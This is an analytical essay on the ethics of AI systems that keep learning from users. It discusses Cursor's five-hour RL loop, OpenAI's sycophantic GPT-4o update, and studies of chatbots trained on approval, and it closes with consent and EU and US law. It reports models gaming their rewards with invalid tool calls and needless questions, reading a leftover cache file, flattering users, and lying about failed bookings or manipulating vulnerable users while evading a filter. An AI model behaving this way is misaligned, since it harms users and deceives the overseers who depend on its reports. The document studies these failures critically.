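### Sharing, taking turns and paying

Sharing exploration between groups, as the Nash solution does, has a serious drawback in medicine. In the hospital example, the pooled records soon show that the new drug's benefit is below 0.7, though it might still be above 0.5. A benefit below 0.7 rules the drug out for patients without kidney disease, but under the Nash solution some of them keep getting it. Once informed experts accept the evidence, London's ban on impermissible gambles forbids this, so the hospital may share the tests only while the drug is still in doubt for both groups. The objection is weaker for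 search advertising, another use that Baek and Farias have in mind, because a poor choice of advertisement usually costs somebody a little money.

Sharing the burden of exploration also requires the learner to know who belongs to which group. Laws or company rules may forbid the use of such data, but *Ethical Bandits*, a working paper on marketing, finds that a ban can lead a bandit algorithm to systematically disadvantage minority consumers when a website has a limited number of places for featured products. Even with the data, somebody has to choose the groups, and a division of the burden that looks fair by race may look unfair by age or income.

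When the same people keep coming back, they can take turns exploring. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies services such as navigation apps, where conditions change from day to day but hold steady within a day. In its example, two drivers set out each morning and choose between two routes, each with a quality that is a random number between 0 and 1. The first driver tries one route and can expect a quality of 0.5. The second takes the same route if it scored at least 0.5 and the other route if not, and can expect 0.625.

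If one driver always went first, the gap between them would reach about 46 after a year. With a random order each day, the gap tends to grow much more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of days. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the app can influence who goes first, it can keep the expected gap below a fixed limit however long people use it. This works well for commuters, but it can't help a patient who enrols in one trial or a family that applies for one mortgage.

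The hospital's lowest-regret policy already explores on the people with the least to lose, and this is easier to defend than Baek and Farias's result suggests. The hospital tests the new drug on kidney patients because it might still be the best drug for them. A benefit of 0.6 would have helped only them. They would also have faced just as many tests if they had been the hospital's only patients. Their complaint is that other patients get the evidence without taking part in the tests, not that the hospital sacrifices them.

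That complaint matters more if the patients have little to lose because of an injustice. Suppose a clinic in a poor district has only weak drugs because nobody has paid for better ones. Under a policy of testing new drugs wherever patients have the least to lose, the clinic would keep receiving them first, and its poverty would become a reason to put its patients at risk.

Payments could deal with the free riding without changing who takes the drug. In the hospital example, pooling reduces the other patients' loss by 23. If they could pass half of that saving to the kidney patients, each group would gain about 11 from pooling, and the total loss would stay at 32 instead of rising to 35. Some researchers have designed payments that persuade users to try less familiar options, but Raghavan and colleagues warn that incentives to explore tend to reduce performance and rely on assumptions about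 how people behave.

The larger problem is that money can't make up for every harm. It can compensate someone for a dull article or a slow route, and perhaps for a delayed loan, but not for a fatal bleed. The lender also has trouble identifying whom to pay, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. It would have to compensate all of them or guess.

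## When learning never finishes

The end-result view depends on learning coming to an end. The hospital's trial of a new dose ended with its last patient, but a system under online fine-tuning may never finish learning, because its developer trains each new version on what users did with the previous one.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the move from training language models once to updating them continually. It treats "continual alignment", in which developers readjust a model as preferences and safety requirements change, as a separate stage of training. If preferences keep changing, the model has no fixed target to converge on.

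A supporter of the end-result view could judge the average over a fixed period, such as a month, but safe weeks would then offset harmful ones, with the drawbacks described earlier. They could instead count every released version as an end result, since it is the finished policy for whoever uses it that day. This gives the constraint something definite to apply to, but it concedes most of the argument, because a developer who releases a version every five hours produces about 1,750 end results a year, and each of them has to comply.

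### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, can already release versions that often. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

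0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training method requires frequent releases because it uses the current version's choices to estimate which changes would raise the reward. Once engineers have made those changes, they need fresh data from the new version, so users work with every intermediate version. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

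Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process in a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each round has five steps:

1. Serve the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users, and collect billions of words and word fragments from their sessions.
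2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Calculate how to adjust the model in light of those rewards, and update it.
4. Run the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark, to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, release the checkpoint and start again.

A full round takes about five hours. Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest but real improvements in a product people use all day. None of these figures measures whether the code was secure.

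The training also produced two cases of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers intended. One involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Engineers originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores −0.4 on average, but an invalid command avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Training therefore came to favour invalid commands on tasks that Composer would probably fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

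The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer could therefore put off a risky edit by asking the user a question. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and without a change to it, Composer would have edited code less and less. Engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

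### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues think training on real users is worth these problems because the usual alternative, simulated coding tasks, can imitate a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then behaves differently.

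They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise without users, in which engineers deleted features from working programs and had the model write them again. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file instead of working them out.

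But in Cursor's own examples, users did little to catch the problems. Engineers caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they also used monitoring tools to catch the cheating in simulations.

The argument also assumes that the reward truly captures what users want, so that raising it improves the model. Jackson and colleagues state this condition openly. Even when it holds, some harms fall on people who aren't users. Suppose Composer writes a login page with a security flaw. The programmer sees that the page works and keeps the code, which counts as a success. Three months later, a thief uses the flaw to steal customers' data. The customers never used Composer, so they had no way to give it a bad rating. By the time of the theft, a five-hour loop could have run more than 400 times, rewarding similar mistakes whenever programmers kept the code.

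Programming is well suited to learning from users, because bad code often fails soon after someone runs it. Users usually react to Composer's code within an hour. In conversation, people may never discover that an answer was bad, and they may like it for the same quality that makes it harmful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several changes in one update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

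The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that a new version had to go through measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts, and events then moved quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
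- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the release, then spent two days watching early use and feedback.
- **Sunday 27 April:** Staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare harmful replies could have reached many of them.

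Within three days, real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, as Cursor's argument would predict. But users' approval had helped the faulty version get through its trial. The response was also slow by the standards of continual training, since a five-hour loop could have released about 19 versions between Thursday and Monday, each trained on people's reactions to the one before.

OpenAI restored a more balanced model, but this did not help anyone whom ChatGPT had encouraged to act on an impulse over the weekend. The episode still ended well under the version of the end-result view in which only the final policy matters.

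The case is less clear-cut on the evidence-relative view. Favourable data and only vague doubts might seem to excuse OpenAI's release, but its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. Under Freedman's standard, a medical trial must be able to settle the disagreement that justifies it. The disagreement between doubtful testers and approving users might have justified a small trial. But OpenAI's A/B test recorded ratings and patterns of use, so it couldn't show whether people liked the model because it flattered them.

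OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an opt-in testing stage for some updates. Sycophancy persisted despite those changes. In October 2026, PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

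### Two users in a hundred

In an earlier experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how much further training on approval can go. They had a small language model that already had safety training talk to simulated users, and they collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until satisfaction stopped rising.

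The experiments covered four settings. In one, people talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use and rated it highly if it supported what they wanted to do. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth they asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

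Those experiments had every user reward bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Background notes described members of one group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only this group rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when the group made up just 2% of users, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in its members and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the most reward. The result also held when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

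A limit on average harm might not prevent this. Suppose a developer allows at most 5% of conversations to encourage something dangerous. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that harms all of them and nobody else has a rate of 2%, which is within the limit but amounts to 200,000 people in a service with 10 million users. Joseph and colleagues worried that a small share of unfair decisions might always fall on the same people, and here training selects those people because they are vulnerable.

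The remedies did less than Williams and colleagues expected. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model switched from lying about failed bookings to another deception, steering people away from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

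Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as it had before training. That makes sense if the model behaves harmfully only with certain people, because a general benchmark doesn't include them.

No real person took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting involving advice on harmful choices was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on approval can lead a model to single out vulnerable people, but not how often commercial training has this effect.

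*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended three of the settings to 11 models, with half the simulated users vulnerable in each setting. Larger models did less targeted harm in the therapy setting (the correlation with size was −0.84), but more when acting as a general chatbot that gave advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Further tests traced the difference to features of the settings, such as whether the model was acting as a therapist and whether it had to infer a user's vulnerability from the way they wrote. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a compatible explanation for sycophancy in larger models, which is that they are better at working out what a user already believes. In the 11-model study, most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would turn harmful.

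Eshuijs and colleagues also identify a partial protection. Their training compared five answers to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforced what the model already tended to say. Williams and colleagues selected the ten best-rated conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful answer could be included if it scored well. A developer's choice of training method may therefore affect how much of the original safety training survives.

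### Training on real approval

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, provide evidence from real users. They worked at Meta, whose chatbot lets people mark a reply with a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a separate model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each:

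| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When hearts were given the highest weight in training, the model sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was still typing. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts, partly because users seldom reward a refusal, even a correct one.

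The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a reasonable compromise, but they found it by testing different weights on the public. Needless goodbyes are easy to spot, but if the same reward had made the model slightly too encouraging about a risky decision, no one could have told from the number of hearts.

A harm can even look like progress, as tests of a mental-health chatbot showed. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, on signs of how users would behave later. Before release, they tried different rewards on simulated users, starting from 1,500 real conversations. Rewarding agreement alone achieved about 95% of the predicted gain in returning users. Signs of distress fell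 too, but users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that people were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

Zhu and colleagues chose a combination of 26 signals, which raised predicted return rates without reducing the distress that users expressed. In a live test, more users came back and signs of therapeutic progress improved. This is good evidence for testing rewards on simulated users before real ones, especially since the simulations had predicted the direction of 86% of the clear changes in earlier live experiments. However, the researchers could not measure changes in users' symptoms at this scale, so the live test does not show whether users got better.

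They also found that a reward can work well for choosing among replies but badly for training. When they trained a model directly on the same 26 signals, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and users in the simulation lost interest more often.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without ratings altogether and learn from what the user writes next. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the complaint to the model and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer. The training signal for a word is

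log(probability after seeing the complaint / probability before).

A word whose probability drops from 0.60 to 0.15 gets a signal of about −1.4, so training makes it less likely. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark in the main comparison, though only slightly on some.

The method also adapts quickly to individuals. In a simulation, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges with one user. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless requests from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If every user's copy changes after every exchange, a developer has no single version to test before release.

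### Keeping safety training through repeated updates

Updates can make a model less safe even when nobody rewards anything harmful. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two safe models on ordinary instructions, then tested them with attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded against one model 2.1% of the time before this training and 12.7% of the time after it was trained on 3,000 harmless examples chosen at random.

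Bach and colleagues picture the safe versions of a model as lying in a basin with steep edges, so that a small further change can suddenly remove much of the protection. They require the model to stay inside the basin throughout training, "not just at convergence". With D(t) standing for the safety margin lost between the original model and the version after update t, and δ for a small tolerance, the rule is

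D(t) ≤ δ for every update t.

Checking this rule after every update would take too much computation, so Bach and colleagues look for training examples that do less damage. Some examples would change the model much more than others, often because they call for a short answer where the safe model would write a longer one. The researchers leave those out and train on examples with a moderate effect. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the model above from 12.7% to 5.8%, a large improvement for a simple method. But that is still almost three times the original rate, and it could rise again if the developer keeps updating the model.

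Their rule measures the loss from the original model, which matters when updates never stop. Suppose a developer compares each version only with the one before, using a test that can't detect a drop of less than one percentage point. If every update lowers the rate of safe answers by 0.1 points, each one passes. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at one update every five hours, the rate has fallen by 10 points. Comparing each version with the original model would reveal the decline.

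### Reward, update or release test

Developers can therefore apply a constraint at three points:

| Where the constraint applies | What it controls | What it can miss | View it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | What training favours on balance | Harm that earns enough approval | End-result |
| Each update | How unsafe any new version may become | Harm hidden by the average | Every-decision |
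| A test before release | Which versions reach the public | Harm nobody thought to test for | Evidence-relative |

A constraint in the reward is the easiest to add, and developers can adjust it as problems appear. But a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty, so the constraint doesn't require any particular version of the system to stay within a limit. It suits the end-result view only if training eventually settles on an acceptable balance. Cursor's engineers had to repair their reward after the model learned to exploit it, and they can expect to do so again in a training loop that never ends.

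A limit on each update suits the every-decision view better because it applies to every version that people use. The method for safe training on human judgements described earlier has a proof of such a limit but has been tested only at small scale. Bach and colleagues work with full-sized models but offer no guarantee. Both approaches measure average behaviour, so a supporter of the every-decision view would also have to identify who belongs to vulnerable groups and set separate limits for them.

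A release test also applies to every version, but it can only cover harms that somebody already suspects. It therefore fits the evidence-relative view, as long as developers keep adding tests as they learn more and take their own testers' doubts seriously. On that view, OpenAI had a stronger duty to test for sycophancy after April 2025 than before, though it already had some duty because its staff had discussed the problem earlier.

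Each new release is also another chance for an unsafe version to pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe versions, and every version is slightly over the limit, a five-hour loop will release about 88 unsafe versions in a year. FairBandits solved a similar problem by shrinking the permitted risk of error with the square of the round number. If a developer did the same, the last test of the first year could have an error risk of about one in 100 million, but the total risk would stay below 5% however long the loop ran. By the usual formulas, that last test would need only about six times as many conversations as a test with a 5% risk, so the problem is manageable even for a system that never stops learning.

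Choosing the right conversations for the test is harder. Williams and colleagues found that when another model read conversations like those used in training, it could recognise open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler manipulation. General benchmarks detected neither. A useful release test therefore has to include people like the vulnerable 2%, in the situations where they use the model. The developer has those conversations, but outside testers usually don't.

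## Whether consent and oversight change what is owed

A patient who joins a drug trial hears about the risks, signs a form and can leave at any time. A loan applicant usually doesn't know that the lender's program makes some decisions in order to learn from the results, and a chatbot user may not realise that a thumbs-up helps train the next version. If consent lets a doctor do things to a patient that would otherwise be wrong, the people who run lending programs and chatbots could ask for it too, and might then owe less to those who gave it.

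### Knowing and being able to refuse

Agreement counts for little unless people know what they are agreeing to and could say no. Even in trials, people sometimes misunderstand what they are agreeing to. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* reports a survey about joining trials of HIV-prevention drugs, in which 60% of the adolescents who responded thought the researcher would assign them to whichever group was best for their health. Someone who joins a trial believing this has not knowingly agreed to random assignment.

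*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't seek consent for A/B tests and rarely tell users about them. It describes the risk as usually minimal. For sensitive or deceptive experiments, it suggests that researchers use a website they control, where they can ask for consent or, if advance notice would spoil the results, explain the experiment afterwards. Explaining afterwards is better than never telling people, but by then anyone who would have refused has already taken part.

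The lender has more trouble with the second point, because an applicant who needs money will agree to whatever the application requires. The lender could make refusal a real option by using a fixed rule, with no exploration, to assess anyone who declines. Applicants who expect to pass the fixed rule would have reason to choose it, while those who expect to fail would have reason to choose exploration as their only chance of a loan. But the lender would then learn mostly about people who expected the fixed rule to reject them.

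### Experiments that nobody designs in detail

In an ordinary A/B test, a person picks the two versions and decides when to stop. A bandit algorithm can choose what to try, and on whom, without anyone reviewing each choice. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) called this autonomous experimentation in *Exploring or Exploiting?*. They applied three established principles of research ethics to it: protect users' autonomy, minimise their risk, and distribute the risk fairly. They were most concerned about transport, health care and other services that large populations depend on. Experiments at Facebook had already caused public controversy, but Bird and colleagues thought that the risks of autonomous systems had received too little attention, and that some of the usual remedies might not work for them.

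Consent to open-ended learning depends on constraints, so it can't replace them. A drug trial's consent form can name the drugs being compared, but nobody has yet seen the replies that a chatbot under online fine-tuning will write next month. Its users can agree only to a procedure and to whatever limits the developer promises to keep. An ethics board that reviews the plan in advance has the same difficulty. Without firm limits, neither the users nor the board would know what they had approved.

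Later proposals differ on how much consent should count. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) treats autonomy as a separate principle, under which researchers should tell people that they are contributing to AI development and let them decline, since many may not want to support it. McKee used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences. Among those that collected data from people, only 17.5% reported getting consent, though some researchers may have gotten it without mentioning it.

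Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, suggest choosing the test with the highest value of

expected information gained − expected ethical harm − expected cost.

The formula measures harm as a weighted sum covering fairness, privacy and other values. To use it, a team must estimate the harm its testing may do, which few teams seem to attempt. But the formula lets a large enough gain outweigh any harm, including harm to people who never agreed to the test. Gupta and colleagues also warn that two tests with the same expected harm can distribute it very differently.

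### Testing a change or imposing it on everyone

Defenders of online experiments have a good reply to demands for consent. Companies, schools and hospitals change what they do all the time without asking anyone. They argue that if a company may give everyone version A, or everyone version B, it may also give each version to half its users to find out which is better.

The education company Pearson once tested encouraging messages in its software for mathematics and computer science students, showing them at some schools and not others. Pearson drew public criticism when the media reported the test, though nobody seems to have minded the earlier software, which had no messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made the software worse if it had followed its instincts and added messages for everyone.

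In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) investigated whether people generally react this way. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants read about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, some that the director hung posters of them in every treatment room, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one of the two methods. On average, participants rated the badge 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment only 2.74.

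The researchers found similar gaps in six of seven non-medical topics, including self-driving cars and pension plans, and also among health-care workers. In four of the experiments, they also classified people's reasons. Of those who read about a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made the same complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

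Critics doubted that people were objecting to experiments as such. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) imagine serving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat the first and a different 30% can't eat the second, 30% will object to each dessert alone, but 60% will object to choosing between them at random. They re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios, estimating how people would have rated whichever option they liked less. That option averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared.

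Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. Rating all three removes the dessert problem, and 24% still objected to the test but to neither policy. Opinion was divided, though, as 44% of participants rated the test the worst of the three options and 37% rated it the best.

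Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis later ran seven studies with participants from several Western countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found an aversion to experiments only when they repeated an earlier study exactly. The other six studies changed the wording and other details. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that these studies changed too many things at once to show which changes mattered. On this evidence, a substantial minority dislikes experiments in some situations, and how an experiment is described matters a great deal.

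That minority can still influence what organisations do. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that when programmes had uncertain effects, Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce them on a large scale than to phase them in so that researchers could study them. OpenAI's full release of its GPT-4o update likewise amounted to an experiment with no comparison group.

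The argument against treating tests more strictly than untested changes is sound, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable without consent. Meyer and colleagues themselves say it is often reasonable to insist on consent before imposing an untested policy. Their argument also covers only part of what a learning system does, because it concerns options that are acceptable and about equally promising. When UCB passes over a better-looking applicant to fund one from group A, the lender can't defend the choice by saying that always funding group A would have been just as reasonable.

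Random assignment also treats people in the same position unequally, a drawback that a uniform policy avoids. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to some people and not others, and some of those left out thought this unfair. A lottery is easy to defend when there isn't enough money for everyone, as with the lender's single loan. But a website can show every user the same page, so what the company learns has to justify the unequal treatment.

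### Harms that consent does not cover

Consent can permit a risk to the person who gives it. An adult may take a new drug partly to help later patients, and if the drug turns out to be worse than the existing treatment, the hospital has not wronged someone who understood that risk. The other requirements of medical ethics still apply, so a hospital can't give a volunteer a dose that every expert rejects.

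Consent justifies much less when other people bear the risk. The owner of a self-driving car may agree to try new software, but the people in other cars and on the pavement have not. Gupta and colleagues cite Tesla's tests on public roads in California, which drew wide criticism because of crashes. Similarly, if a programmer accepts AI-written code and a thief uses a flaw in it to steal customers' data, the customers never agreed to that risk.

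If a lender favours the applicant from group A in order to learn about that group, it would need the consent of the applicant from group C, who loses the loan. The applicant from group A gains and has no reason to object.

Suppose all three applicants agree to the procedure. If group C is an ethnic minority and the program keeps passing its members over, the applicants' agreement doesn't cover the rest of the minority, who will face the same program later and may decide not to apply. US law also limits what people can agree to for themselves. In *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974), the Supreme Court said that employees can't waive in advance their rights under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

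### Testing only on volunteers

Developers can avoid testing on unwilling people by using volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do for some updates after the GPT-4o episode. Volunteers can easily report an irritating tone or a broken feature, but they may differ from other users. Meyer and colleagues warn that people who dislike experiments are less likely to join and more likely to drop out, so a change that looks good in a small test may do less for the public.

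Rare harms are the greatest danger because a trial with volunteers can miss them. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable to harmful encouragement, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and they are half as likely as others to volunteer. A group of 1,000 volunteers would then include about ten vulnerable users. If a new version harms one vulnerable user in ten, there is a 35% chance that it harms none of the volunteers. Released to 10 million users, it would harm about 20,000 people.

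A larger test group would help only if the vulnerable people who volunteer resemble those who don't. People who join a test to give feedback may be unusually alert to bad advice, and knowing about the test may change how they behave. They may also like being flattered as much as anyone else. The small group that tried the GPT-4o update, for example, approved of it.

A developer could deliberately recruit vulnerable volunteers and give them extra support and supervision. This would improve the evidence but weaken the consent, because the people most likely to be harmed by a manipulative chatbot may also be the least able to judge the risk. Testing with simulated users avoids that problem, but only for harms the developer knows how to simulate.

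### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. It exempts much research and development, but not tests in real-world conditions. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company that wants to try a high-risk lending system on the public before release needs a national authority to approve its plan. The test must normally end within six months, though it can be extended once for another six. The company also needs informed consent from the people in the test (the Act makes a limited exception for law enforcement), and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A lender can reverse a loan refusal if it acts quickly, but a physical injury caused by a system can't be reversed.

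These conditions apply to testing before release. A lender whose system keeps learning afterwards doesn't need its applicants' consent under the AI Act. Article 15 instead requires developers to design such a system so that biased outputs are as unlikely as possible to distort the data it learns from later, and to counter any feedback loops that remain. The greedy lender's permanent refusal of group C is a plain example of such a loop. A lender must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but the Act doesn't require it to say that the system is exploring. (Data protection law separately requires companies to tell people how they use personal data.)

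The Act also lets a system change as it learns without a new assessment, provided the developer set out in advance how it may change and the original assessment covered those changes. They then don't count as a substantial modification. The developer's plan resembles a trial's stopping rule in that both are set in advance.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The postponed duties include those in Article 15. For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The rules on real-world testing are in a different chapter, which kept its original date of 2 August 2026. A lending system already in service in December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later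 changes significantly, and lawyers may disagree about whether a system that changes itself meets that condition.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Lenders could use such data to check whether exploration falls mainly on one ethnic group.

Oddly, the Act's testing rules let people in a six-month test refuse, leave and ask for the decision to be reversed, but give none of those rights to someone who applies a year after release and may face the same kind of exploration.

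### Whether US law allows a learning period

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds including race, sex and religion in any aspect of a credit transaction. It makes no exception for a lender who is still learning. If groups A, B and C were races, a lender using UCB would break the law the first time the algorithm favoured an applicant because the lender had little data on their race.

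FairBandits would also break the law once its lottery ended and it began to refuse whole races, even if the group averages it relied on were accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men towards their pensions because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that this was true but still found the practice unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live longer than the average man. Meritocratic fairness between groups can therefore be illegal from the first decision to the last if the groups are protected.

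The law also covers some neutral rules that have unequal effects. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that the final result was fair. The Court held that the final result didn't excuse the test's effect on the Black candidates who were excluded for failing it. The decision clearly rejects, for employment, the idea that a good average can make up for unfair treatment along the way.

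Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 came closest to allowing a learning period. An employer could use a selection test before it had full evidence that the test was valid, as long as it already had substantial evidence and was carrying out a study to supply the rest. A bandit algorithm that starts with no evidence would not qualify. If the study failed to show that the test was valid, the employer could not use this provision as a defence, so it bore the legal risk of learning while hiring.

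Early unfairness often goes unpunished. Twenty decisions are rarely enough to prove an unequal effect, and a 2025 executive order made such cases a low priority for federal agencies. But Congress wrote the rule on unequal effects in employment into statute in 1991, so workers can still sue, and weak enforcement does not make an employer's early mistakes lawful.

### Who answers for what a system learns

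The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning systems make it hard to hold anyone responsible. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behavior. A system that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. He concluded that blaming them would be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

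Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied that no technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable. People decide how to design and use these systems, and they can decide who will answer for them. A company can choose not to release a product that it can't understand or control well enough to accept responsibility for.

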